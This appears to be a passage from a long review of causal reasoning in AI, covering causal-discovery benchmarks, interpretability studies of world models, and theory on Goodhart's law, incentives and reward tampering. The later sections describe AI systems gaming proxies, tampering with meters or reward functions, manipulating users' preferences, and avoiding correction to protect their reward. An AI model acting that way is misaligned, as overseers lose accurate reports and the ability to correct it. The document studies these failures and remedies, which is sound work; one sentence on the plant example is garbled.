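| A treatment helps one group and harms another | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues call the structure in the top row a surrogate trap. The agent sees a reported outcome that normally follows the true objective, but one control changes only the report. The barometer's needle was such a control. The agents did comparatively well, producing working repairs in 72% to 78% of these worlds. They could not have done this by choosing whatever moved the reading.

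The result doesn't quite show that the agents recognised the trap. Recommending the reading-only control alongside the real remedy would probably have passed too, because that control doesn't affect the true objective. The agents also had no reason to prefer changing the reading, since their instructions explained how the researchers would grade them, and a repair that changed only the reading would have scored zero. The failures in this row are therefore mistakes about causes. They are little evidence of whether an agent would deliberately game a score if it were rewarded for the reading.

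Almost every attempt failed when the loss had two independent causes. Agents rarely recommended repairs for both, so they typically fell short of the 90% mark even when they had correctly dealt with one. The GPT-6 models repaired at least half of the worlds in which two controls had to work together, so the difficulty of coordinating two controls does not fully explain these failures. Agents may stop looking after fixing one cause because that fix produces a real improvement.

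### Simple programs on the same tasks

Conventional programs often match or beat the agents. In ACED, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that takes a single batch of measurements, ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best dose. The program found working repairs in 51% of worlds, compared with 53% for the best agent, GPT-6 Astra. However, the program could not explain the mechanism well, and it repaired none of the worlds with two causes.

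The contrast was greater in Causal Discovery Bench. A program that ran regressions on ordinary observations found exactly the right causes in 296 of 300 trials, using a fifth of the default budget. Six language models did so in 16 of 48 episodes in total, although their budgets were at least five times what the program used.

In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) made a similar comparison on the harder task of recovering a whole causal diagram. The systems had four to seven variables, and the agents received 15 to 50 records and could make a small number of interventions. The best program used the PC algorithm, which determines some of the arrows from patterns of independence in the records, and then intervened to determine the rest. The score combines the share of claimed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found.

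| | Overall score | Claimed arrows that were right | True arrows found |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC algorithm with interventions | 42.7% | 66.9% | 32.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Random diagrams | 23.6% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 36.3% | 19.3% |

The algorithm found only slightly more of the true arrows than Sonnet 4.6 but made far fewer false claims. Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.1% from records alone, which was higher than its score when it could also intervene. It seems to have used its interventions badly, although the samples were small.

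Deb and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as a "benchmark audit and calibration report". Their diagrams contained so many arrows that a random guess often matched some, which makes low scores hard to interpret. They tested only two models, neither current, on eight systems at each level of difficulty. The models could not run code and, in the version that produced these scores, had to work from the raw numbers. With the least data, Sonnet 4.6 beat the algorithm 32% to 15% on the larger systems.

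The programmers had already supplied the assumptions that made each procedure work, such as that effects are linear and that no common cause is hidden, whereas an agent has to work out a suitable method itself. These defeats therefore don't show that the agents lack something the programs have. The comparison is still a good reason for someone who just needs the right answer to let the agent use a standard statistical program. In Causal Discovery Bench, giving agents basic statistical tools helped them more than multiplying their budget by 125.

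### Questions in place of experiments

An agent that can intervene is free of the limit that the causal hierarchy theorem places on passive records. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, claim that there is a further obstacle, which arises from how language models learn. Two different causal diagrams can produce nearly identical lists of correlations, so the texts describing them differ by only a few words. For a model that scores possible answers by their similarity to what it has seen, they prove that the difference between two scores is at most

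Bκ√(2δ),

where δ measures how different the two cases look to the model, κ sets the scale of its internal features, and B limits how heavily it can weight them. By their estimate, δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, so doubling that number halves the largest possible difference in score. The proof assumes that training barely alters the network's internal features, and ordinary training need not satisfy this.

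In the proposed remedy, a language model first suggests several causal diagrams. A separate program picks an intervention on which the diagrams disagree, asks the model what the intervention would do, raises the probability of the diagrams that match the answer, and then repeats the process. On the task of inferring causation from lists of correlations, this method raised the score of one model, GLM-5.1, from 34 to 93 out of 100.

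However, the "experiments" in this procedure are questions to a language model, and nobody intervenes on anything. The model has only the original list of correlations, so its answers cannot add information that the list lacked. Roy and Parbhoo argue that the answers carry the same logical content as physical experiments if the model is reliable enough. But when two diagrams fit the list equally well, the model has no basis for answering reliably about where they differ. The improvement is better evidence that breaking a long deduction into short questions helps than that experimenting does. Their larger test, with up to 24 variables, is weak evidence even of that, because the correct answer to every question in it is "no". A program that always output "no" would score 100%, while their method scored 86% at best.

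### Choosing experiments in AI research

Agents have done much better in AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight new research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. At least two experts tried each task, and their best attempt was the standard for comparison.

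Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing each participant needed to reach the same result. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model very probably beat them, but by an uncertain margin. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

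This is good evidence of skill at choosing interventions. Each experiment changes something about how a model is built or trained, and a researcher who could not predict which changes were worth trying would waste most of the 40 hours. But a researcher can raise a score without knowing which of several changes raised it. Claude Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, whereas experts usually made one change at a time. The strongest experts also measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check its results. Agents in ACED had a similar weakness and found working repairs more often than they could explain them.

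The tasks also gave quick and reliable feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of them, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, went from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts had worked with the rule, so the second figure understates how the model would compare with people who also lacked it. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance.

### Familiar subjects and missing human baselines

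Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts in TasteVal but fully succeeded in only 17% of the worlds in ACED. Prior knowledge could plausibly explain the difference. Language models learn from a vast amount of text about how to train AI systems, which helps in TasteVal even though the tasks are new. ACED is designed so that knowledge of greenhouses doesn't help, and such knowledge could mislead the model.

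Jaffe and Sherburn's analysis of the solutions is consistent with this. They had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how far each departed from published methods. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained an invented component. The experts' submissions contained none either, and 72% of them combined known methods. People evidently succeed at these tasks by drawing on familiar techniques too, so the models' use of such techniques is not a reason to dismiss their results.

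Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra succeeded in Causal Discovery Bench when the variable names were random strings. The tasks also differ in their scoring. TasteVal reports a trustworthy score after each attempt and rewards partial progress, whereas ACED hides the true objective and sets a pass mark of 90%. A fair test would vary only familiarity by running the same worlds twice, once with causal roles that match real greenhouses and once with random roles. Chen and colleagues propose a step in this direction, with worlds in which knowledge of the subject narrows the search without giving away the answer.

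TasteVal also differs from the other tests in comparing models with people. ACED, Causal Discovery Bench and the Active Causal Discovery Benchmark compare them with the correct answer and with programs, and none of the three reports how people would do. An acceptance rate of 17% is poor compared with a perfect score, but it might be respectable compared with what engineers could achieve with 15 experiments and no useful knowledge of the system.

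One of the few direct comparisons between people and models is the blicket-detector experiment by Precup and others, which used only four objects. The table shows how often each group identified both the right objects and the rule, which was either that the machine needs all of those objects or that it needs any one of them.

| | Machine needs all the objects | Machine needs any one |
|---|---|---|
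| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes an earlier finding that language-model agents reliably infer "any" rules but fail on "all" rules, much as adults tend to. The table shows the same difference, although GPT-5 largely overcame it. In successful attempts at the "all" rule, GPT-5 used about 10 tests on average and the adults about 11, while the six best-performing adults needed 8.5. A third of the adults failed with only four objects, so we cannot assume that people would do well with 25 controls.

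## Evidence from inside trained networks

Correct answers alone can leave it unclear what a system has learned, as the clues in CLadder's wording showed. If a network's settings are public, researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. They mostly look for a world model, which here means an internal representation of the situation behind the data, such as the position of the pieces in a game. A causal model must also represent what actions would change. But a network can hardly work out the effect of an action on a situation it doesn't represent.

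### Reading activations and editing them

A probe is a small, separate program that predicts a variable from a network's activations. For a network that forecasts the harbour's storms, a researcher could record the activations and the true air pressure on thousands of days, then train a probe to predict the pressure. If the probe is accurate on new days, the activations contain information about pressure.

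A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. The activations may carry only the needle's reading, from which the probe can estimate the pressure, or a powerful probe may do the calculation itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies Pearl's ladder to the problem. A successful probe establishes an association, whereas the claim that a variable controls the output is about an intervention. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns that research on network internals tends to produce false positives.

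To test whether the network uses the variable, the researcher interrupts the calculation, changes the activations so that they represent low pressure, and lets the network finish. The storm forecast should then rise. A common version, activation patching, takes the new activations from another input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes running the network on a normal input and on a corrupted one that spoils the answer, then copying one component's activations from the first run into the second. A score near 1 means this change alone restores the correct output.

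Edits to a network's internal state can also mislead. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023), edits guided by probes changed the probes' readings and the network's answers, but the new answer was almost never the one that the edited value implied. Editing a variable that should have made no difference also disrupted the answers. For such an experiment to be convincing, researchers therefore need to predict the new answer beforehand and include edits that should have no effect.

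### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on records of Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The network received only lists of moves from 20 million games of random legal play, without the rules or any information that there was a board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because another version, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

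The researchers trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for similar probes on a network with random settings. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time, so even a random network passes on some information about the board.

Simpler linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work if they are trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of what colour it is. A probe can fail because the researcher looked for the wrong variable.

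Li, Hopkins and colleagues then edited the network's internal representation of the board. They chose one square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified that square differently. They repeated this in each later layer, because the network otherwise tended to restore the original board from its record of earlier moves. Finally, they compared the network's highest-ranked moves with the legal moves on the edited board, and counted how many of the ranked moves were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

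| | Average errors if the edit had no effect | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 positions that can arise in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is the stronger evidence, because those positions could not have occurred in any training game. The experiment shows that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves. The network probably also has some knowledge of effects, because it can keep that representation up to date only by working out which discs each move flips. Yuan and Søgaard recovered the board from seven other language models trained on the game, with up to 99% accuracy (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025).

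### A street map that seemed incoherent

A system can predict legal moves in some games without keeping track of the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until all are full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore proposed a test of coherence. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, a system with an accurate model should allow the same continuations after both.

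The researchers tested networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then replaced some of the turns with random detours.

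| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes, altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes with a 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes with a 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the real map.

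Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk network. Their probes could reliably identify 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they chose pairs of intersections that were each one turn from the same destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at the first intersection, they replaced the network's activation pattern for that intersection with the pattern for the second. The network then chose the correct turn for the second intersection in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% when they used patterns for random intersections and 0% when they made no edit.

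In another experiment, the researchers inserted the pattern for an intersection and gave the network a turn to make. For 77% of the streets tested, the pattern that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection. This comes closer to testing a causal model than the Othello edits do, because it concerns the result of an action.

The network still made mistakes because it stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns. If the signal for the taxi's true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal was weakest late in a route when the destination was still far away. This situation made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test data.

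Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move. The share of ordinary routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on routes with forced detours rose only from 63% to 72%. Losing track of position therefore seems to explain most of the errors on ordinary routes, but strengthening the signal removed only about a quarter of the failures on routes with detours.

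The two networks trained on shortest routes appear to lack a map. Probes could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other, although both represented the direction of the destination. The 2024 conclusion therefore holds for these two networks, but not for what the random-walk network had stored.

The same pattern appeared in Othello, where the network trained on random games did well on the coherence tests and one trained on championship games did badly. Random moves resemble experiments because they include choices no sensible driver or player would make, so the data includes what happens after those choices. But the random datasets were far larger, with 91 million random routes compared with 2.9 million shortest routes, and 20 million random games compared with about 140,000 championship games. The amount of data may therefore explain part of the difference.

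### Orbits without gravity

A network can also represent a situation well enough to predict it without representing the law that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. Newton's law is also useful for questions other than where a planet will go next, so the researchers trained the network further on a small sample of the forces acting on planets and checked its predictions of the rest.

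The network did this badly. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described its answers in each of five sets of solar systems, and got five different formulas. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. One of the formulas they found was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they ran the search on a comparison model trained on the true masses, positions and velocities, it found the correct law every time.

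The comparison is a little unfair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit and the network received only positions. The network could hardly have inferred all the masses in the formula from that data. But this doesn't obviously explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of the failure to how the 2025 study encoded positions. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training. When their network received the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (0.9). When it received only two positions, probes recovered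 the force better than the orbit's dimensions, with an R² of 0.999 for the force.

An ellipse predicts a planet's path as long as nothing disturbs it, whereas Newton's law also predicts what would happen if the sun lost half its mass. The network with the longer view made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour the model that is less useful for interventions. The evidence that the other network had learned Newton's law is weak, however, because it comes only from probes. The sun's pull at any given distance was the same throughout these simulations, so the force depended only on the planet's position, and a probe could find the force in a network that never used it.

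### Inside language models

Language models cover so many subjects that nobody can list all the variables they ought to represent. In METER, Li and colleagues instead traced where three small open models got their information. They marked the relevant evidence in 500 passages and computed saliency scores, which estimate how much each connection between two tokens matters to the answer. When Qwen3-4B had to find a cause stated in the text, the average score from the evidence to the chosen option was 0.169 for correct answers and 0.125 for wrong ones. For intervention and counterfactual questions, the average was about 0.1 for both correct and wrong answers.

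Li and colleagues also ran one intervention, which stopped the answer options from drawing directly on the evidence in the first 24 layers. Accuracy at finding causes fell from 83% to 58%, but accuracy on the other two kinds of question barely changed. They conclude that the model answers those two kinds from prior knowledge and makes little use of the passage. But the evidence could still have reached the options indirectly, through the words of the question. For those two kinds, the flow from the question to the options was more than twice as strong as the flow from the evidence to the options. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model represents any causal links.

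Other studies edit specific content in a network's activations. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) altered a Sudoku network's activations to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. The network's first choice changed in 99% of cases. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), a language model had to learn links between items from a long prompt. Copying in activations from a prompt with different links shifted its predictions towards those links, even ones absent from the prompt it was reading. The model was therefore not just repeating the prompt it was reading, although the copied activations may have contained a memory of the other prompt.

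### Local rules or one coherent model

Vafa and colleagues think their results fit a collection of local rules. A driver could learn thousands of these, such as which way to turn after a certain church, and get around well without being able to draw a map. But the rules would fail on an unfamiliar detour and might contradict each other. A driver with a coherent model would work out every turn from the same map. When Vafa and colleagues retrained an Othello network to output the whole board, its boards often had squares wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves. The network seemed to have recovered just "enough of" the board to determine those moves.

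Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that the original Othello network has an internal model of the board but also uses brittle rules of thumb, so the internal model only partly explains its behaviour. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) found a similar mixture in language models. When asked where the company behind a product has its headquarters, a language model sometimes identifies the company first and sometimes seems to go straight to the answer. Editing the intermediate step had more effect when the model identified the company first.

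Researchers could tell local rules from a coherent model by editing one variable and checking every answer that depends on it. In a network that had learned the harbour's causal model, changing the represented air pressure should change its predictions about both the needle and storms, however the question is worded. Changing the represented needle reading while holding the pressure fixed should not change the storm prediction. If the network had only local rules, some answers would change and others would not. The experiments above don't test this difference between causes and effects, so they show more about whether a network represents a situation than about whether it represents the causal links within it.

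Small networks are convenient for such work because researchers know the true map or board. Some evidence suggests that much larger models also have organised internal mechanisms. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports that models as large as Llama-3.1-405B have a systematic mechanism for tracking what characters in a story believe. But we can infer little about other subjects from a mechanism for one task. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, yet scored only 0.21 for coherence when different clues left the same arrangements possible. Given the Manhattan result, we can't tell from that score alone whether GPT-4 lacked a model of the seats or used one unreliably.

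Outside researchers can't settle this for the leading commercial models, because they have no access to the activations. Researchers who do have access need a separate run for every component to complete a full set of patching experiments, so they often use a faster approximation to choose which components to test. Models that write out their reasoning can keep a variable in the text instead of in their activations, so an experimenter may have to edit the written steps as well.

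## Theory: how an optimiser behaves with and without a causal model

Finding a causal model inside a network would not tell us what the network will do with it, because that also depends on the objective function. An invented example shows how the two combine. A plant manager wants to raise true output, J, which the plant measures directly only at a yearly stocktake. The rest of the time, a meter gives a reading, R, which normally equals J. The manager installs software, tells it to maximise R, and lets it take one of three actions:

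- Switching on control C changes neither R nor J.
- Action T alters the meter, so R rises by 3 and J stays the same.
- Action A repairs a machine, so R and J both rise by 1.

The plant's records make C look best. Half the seasons are good, with an average R of 15, and half are bad, with an average of 10. Operators had C on in 90% of good seasons and 10% of bad ones. Seasons with C on therefore average 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 10 = 14.5, while seasons with C off average 10.5. The difference of 4 comes entirely from the season, which is a confounder. The records also include a few trials of T and A, which show their true effects.

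### Four systems in the same plant

The table compares four systems that the manager might install.

| System | Action chosen | Predicted change in R | Actual change in R | Change in J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-follower: picks whatever goes with high R in the records | C | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Meter-maximiser: correct causal model, objective R | T | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Output-maximiser: correct causal model, objective J | A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
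| Trial-and-error learner: tries each action and keeps what raises R most | T | +3, after trying it | +3 | 0 |

The trial-and-error learner switches each action on, reads the meter before and after, and stores three numbers: 0, 3 and 1. Because these numbers come from interventions, they give it a little causal information about R. But it has no causal model, so it cannot compute the effect of anything it has not tried, and it does not represent J, the seasons or why T works. It still tampers with the meter, as the meter-maximiser does.

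Neither the record-follower nor the meter-maximiser increases true output, but a manager who checks predictions against the meter would notice only the record-follower's failure before the stocktake. The record-follower, which has the wrong causal model, predicted a rise of 4 and the meter did not move. The meter-maximiser predicted a rise of 3 and got it by tampering, so it would pass the check.

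Both failures could also do damage. Suppose switching on C wore out a machine and reduced output by 2 units. The records could still show R higher by 4 with C on, if good seasons were better than bad ones by 7.5 instead of 5. The record-follower would then lower output while predicting a large gain. If T reduced J by 5 but altered the meter enough for R to rise by 3 anyway, both systems that choose T would still choose it, because their calculations don't include J.

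### Goodhart's law and its four types

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it for control. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* argues that at least four mechanisms cause this breakdown, and illustrates them with height as a proxy for basketball skill.

In the regressional type, choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score. A random seven-foot man would probably be worse at basketball than the best player, who is 6'3". Suppose true output varies between plants with a variance of 4, the meter's errors have a variance of 1, and both follow bell curves. If a plant's reading is 5 units above average, its true output is, on average, only 4 units above. Picking the plant with the highest reading is still the best choice. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this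 type just describes the error expected from any imperfect measure.

In the extremal type, the relationship between the measure and the goal fails at extreme values. For example, the tallest man on record, at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. In the adversarial type, someone with other aims exploits the measure, as when players lie about their height.

The causal type arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, such as practising basketball in order to grow taller. Garrabrant tests for it by asking whether the problem disappears when we select among existing cases instead of changing them. A manager who wants to show visitors a busy plant could sensibly invite them in a season when C is on, because output is probably higher then, but switching C on for the visit would not raise output.

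Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, divided the causal type into three cases:

- Someone changes a common cause of the goal and the measure. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on two tests may both rise, but one score then says less about the other.
- Someone changes a link between the goal and the measure. In the plant, this could mean heating the sensor that sends output data to the meter.
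- Someone sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

Action T could be either of the last two, depending on how it alters the meter.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal failures can occur without any false belief about how the variables are related. The meter-maximiser is an example, since all its predictions are correct. Yet Manheim writes in a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, that the causal type is "always a mistake of understanding". In the plant, only the manager made such a mistake, by expecting R to keep tracking J whatever the software did.

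The 2018 paper has a category that fits this situation better, the "cobra effect", in which one party ties another's rewards to a measure and the other raises the measure in a way nobody had considered. The name comes from a story, which may not be true, that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the effect as a form of the adversarial type that can work through any of the causal mechanisms. It can happen without the software being hostile to the manager, since all it requires is an objective that T satisfies better than A does.

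A proxy can itself contain a causal mistake, which a competent optimiser then exploits. One such proxy is the score from a reward network, which imitates people's ratings of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical case in which informative answers are both better and longer. The reward network may learn to score length, and a language model trained on that reward will write longer answers that are no better. Longer answers do raise the language model's score, so the error is in the reward network, which treats a correlate of quality as quality.

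*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates this case and a remedy. In the simulation, people's preferences depend only on content, but the reward network receives a noisy estimate of content and the exact length. Because length gives extra information about content, ordinary statistical fitting gives it some weight, and padding then raises the score. A version that estimates causal effects gives length a weight of about zero.

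This works because length has no effect on preferences in the simulation. Developers of a real reward network would have to know or assume which features people care about for their own sake. They would also lose some accuracy, because length helps predict the ratings of unpadded answers.

Over-optimising a measure can be useless for the intended goal or harmful to it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and proves that the distribution of the gap between measure and goal determines which one occurs. Harm is more likely when the gap is usually small but occasionally enormous. The highest scores then come mostly from enormous errors, so a system that searches hard for high scores mainly finds cases where the measure is badly wrong.

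### When an objective gives a reason to control something

The types of Goodhart's law describe failures, but a designer wants to know beforehand which variables an objective gives the software a reason to influence. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) work this out in *Agent Incentives* using causal influence diagrams, which are causal diagrams with a node for the agent's decision and a node for its utility, the quantity it maximises.

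They say that an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if influencing that variable affects how much utility it gets. To test for one, we take the agent's best decision and give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision, leaving everything else as it was. If expected utility changes, the agent has the incentive. In symbols, the condition is

E[U with X as it would be under decision d] ≠ E[U],

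where U is utility, X is the variable and both sides assume that the agent otherwise decides optimally.

The meter-maximiser's best decision is T, which raises R by 3. If we set the meter's calibration to the value it would have had under A, R does not rise, so the meter-maximiser has an incentive to control the calibration. The output-maximiser's best decision is A, which raises J by 1. Setting the calibration to the value it would have had under T leaves that gain unchanged, so the output-maximiser has no incentive to control it.

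Everitt and colleagues proved that a designer can check for such incentives using only the arrows in a diagram. The diagram allows an incentive over a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to utility. In the plant, a path runs from the decision through the calibration to R, but no arrow leads from the calibration to J.

The decision also affects R through J, so the meter-maximiser has an incentive to raise true output too. If the software had done T but J had risen as it would under A, R would have gone up by 4 instead of 3. A meter-maximiser that could take both actions would do so. When it can take only one, it tampers instead of repairing because T raises R more. The diagram doesn't show which action raises R more, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives.

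These incentives depend on the objective and the environment, not on what the software knows. The record-follower has the same incentive to alter the meter as the meter-maximiser, but does not act on it because it overestimates C. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. A diagram with no harmful incentives is therefore reassuring about any system with that objective, however capable, but finding a harmful incentive shows only what a capable enough system might do.

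The method also leaves out side effects. If the output-maximiser knocked the meter while repairing the machine, R would be wrong even though the software had no incentive to change it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies the same kind of path to intention. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility.

Researchers have applied such diagrams to honesty, deception and manipulation, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). One of the main examples in "Agent Incentives" is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Its posts can change a user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system has an incentive to make users more predictable. The proposed fix is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separate, fixed model of the user's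 original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions does not increase its reward.

This assumes that the designer has drawn the arrows correctly. Everitt and colleagues argue that many of them follow from how people built the system. That is reasonable for the link between a reward program and its inputs, but less convincing for the link between posts and opinions.

### Tampering with the reward

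Reward tampering occurs when an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two forms in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can change the reward function, the program that turns information into a score, or it can corrupt the information that goes into the program. In the plant, rewriting the software to multiply every reading by ten would be the first form. Action T is the second. Reward hacking also includes exploiting a badly chosen reward without tampering.

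They illustrate the first form with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks. If the agent passes the user, the reward function changes to favour diamonds. The agent can also reach squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both to +1 and push all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

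One remedy is for the agent to judge every plan by its current reward function. Rewriting the function then gains it nothing, because rewards from the new function don't count. But its behaviour still depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it predicts that a new function would change them, it has a reason to protect the old one, so in the grid it avoids the user and collects rocks. If it plans as though the current function will control all its later actions, it has no reason to seek or avoid a change, so it passes the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

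This remedy relies on assumptions that are easy to miss. One is that the reward function has no direct effect on the world, which would be false if, for example, other agents could inspect the function before deciding whether to cooperate. The remedy also does not address T, because an unchanged reward function would still receive the altered reading.

To address corrupted inputs, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues discuss rewarding the agent according to its own beliefs about the world. Suppose the plant's software received reward for its best estimate of J, given all the readings and its own past actions. After T, the meter would read 3 higher, but software with a correct causal model would attribute the rise to T and leave its estimate unchanged. T would earn nothing and A would earn 1, so software with the same causal knowledge as the meter-maximiser would have no reason to tamper.

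This remedy works only if the software itself has a correct causal model. It can't be used on the trial-and-error learner, which has no estimate of J to reward. People must also be able to read the estimate accurately, or the software could reach internal states that the reward program misinterprets. Finally, the software must have no incentive to corrupt its own model, and its observations must sometimes reveal true output, as the stocktake does here.

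### Objectives that ignore chosen causal paths

A designer could instead keep R as the objective but remove the part of it that depends on the calibration. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general method for this. The designer marks part of the environment as "delicate", meaning hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. Training scores each action by its effect on reward with the delicate part held at the value it would have had under some default behaviour.

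In the plant, the calibration is the delicate part and the default is to do nothing. With the calibration held fixed, T raises A by 1 and leaves R and C unchanged, so the software chooses A and nobody has to define J for it.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. The modified agent calculates as though the person will stay on the path, finds that the short way earns nothing, and takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short way. It can respond to changes in the delicate part, here the person's position, but has no reason to cause them.

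The main drawback is that the designer needs a causal model or simulator. Over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't measure the effect of an action along selected paths. The action may change an intermediate variable that affects reward both directly and through the delicate part. The calculation then needs the value the variable would have with the action for its direct effect on reward, and the value it would have without the action for its effect on the delicate part. A real experiment can't give the variable both values at once, but a simulator can. The software itself doesn't need a causal model, since even a trial-and-error learner would settle on A if its training scores came from such a simulator.

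A mistake in the designer's model could defeat the method. If the software could also raise R by warming a cable, and the designer had left the cable out of the delicate part, the software would still have an incentive to tamper.

The method also does not prevent unintended changes. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulated recommendation system in which users' preferences were the delicate part. The method slowed the change in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations had some effect. Removing the incentive to change the delicate part therefore makes a system safe only if that part can withstand the system's ordinary behaviour.

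### Approving actions instead of rewarding outcomes

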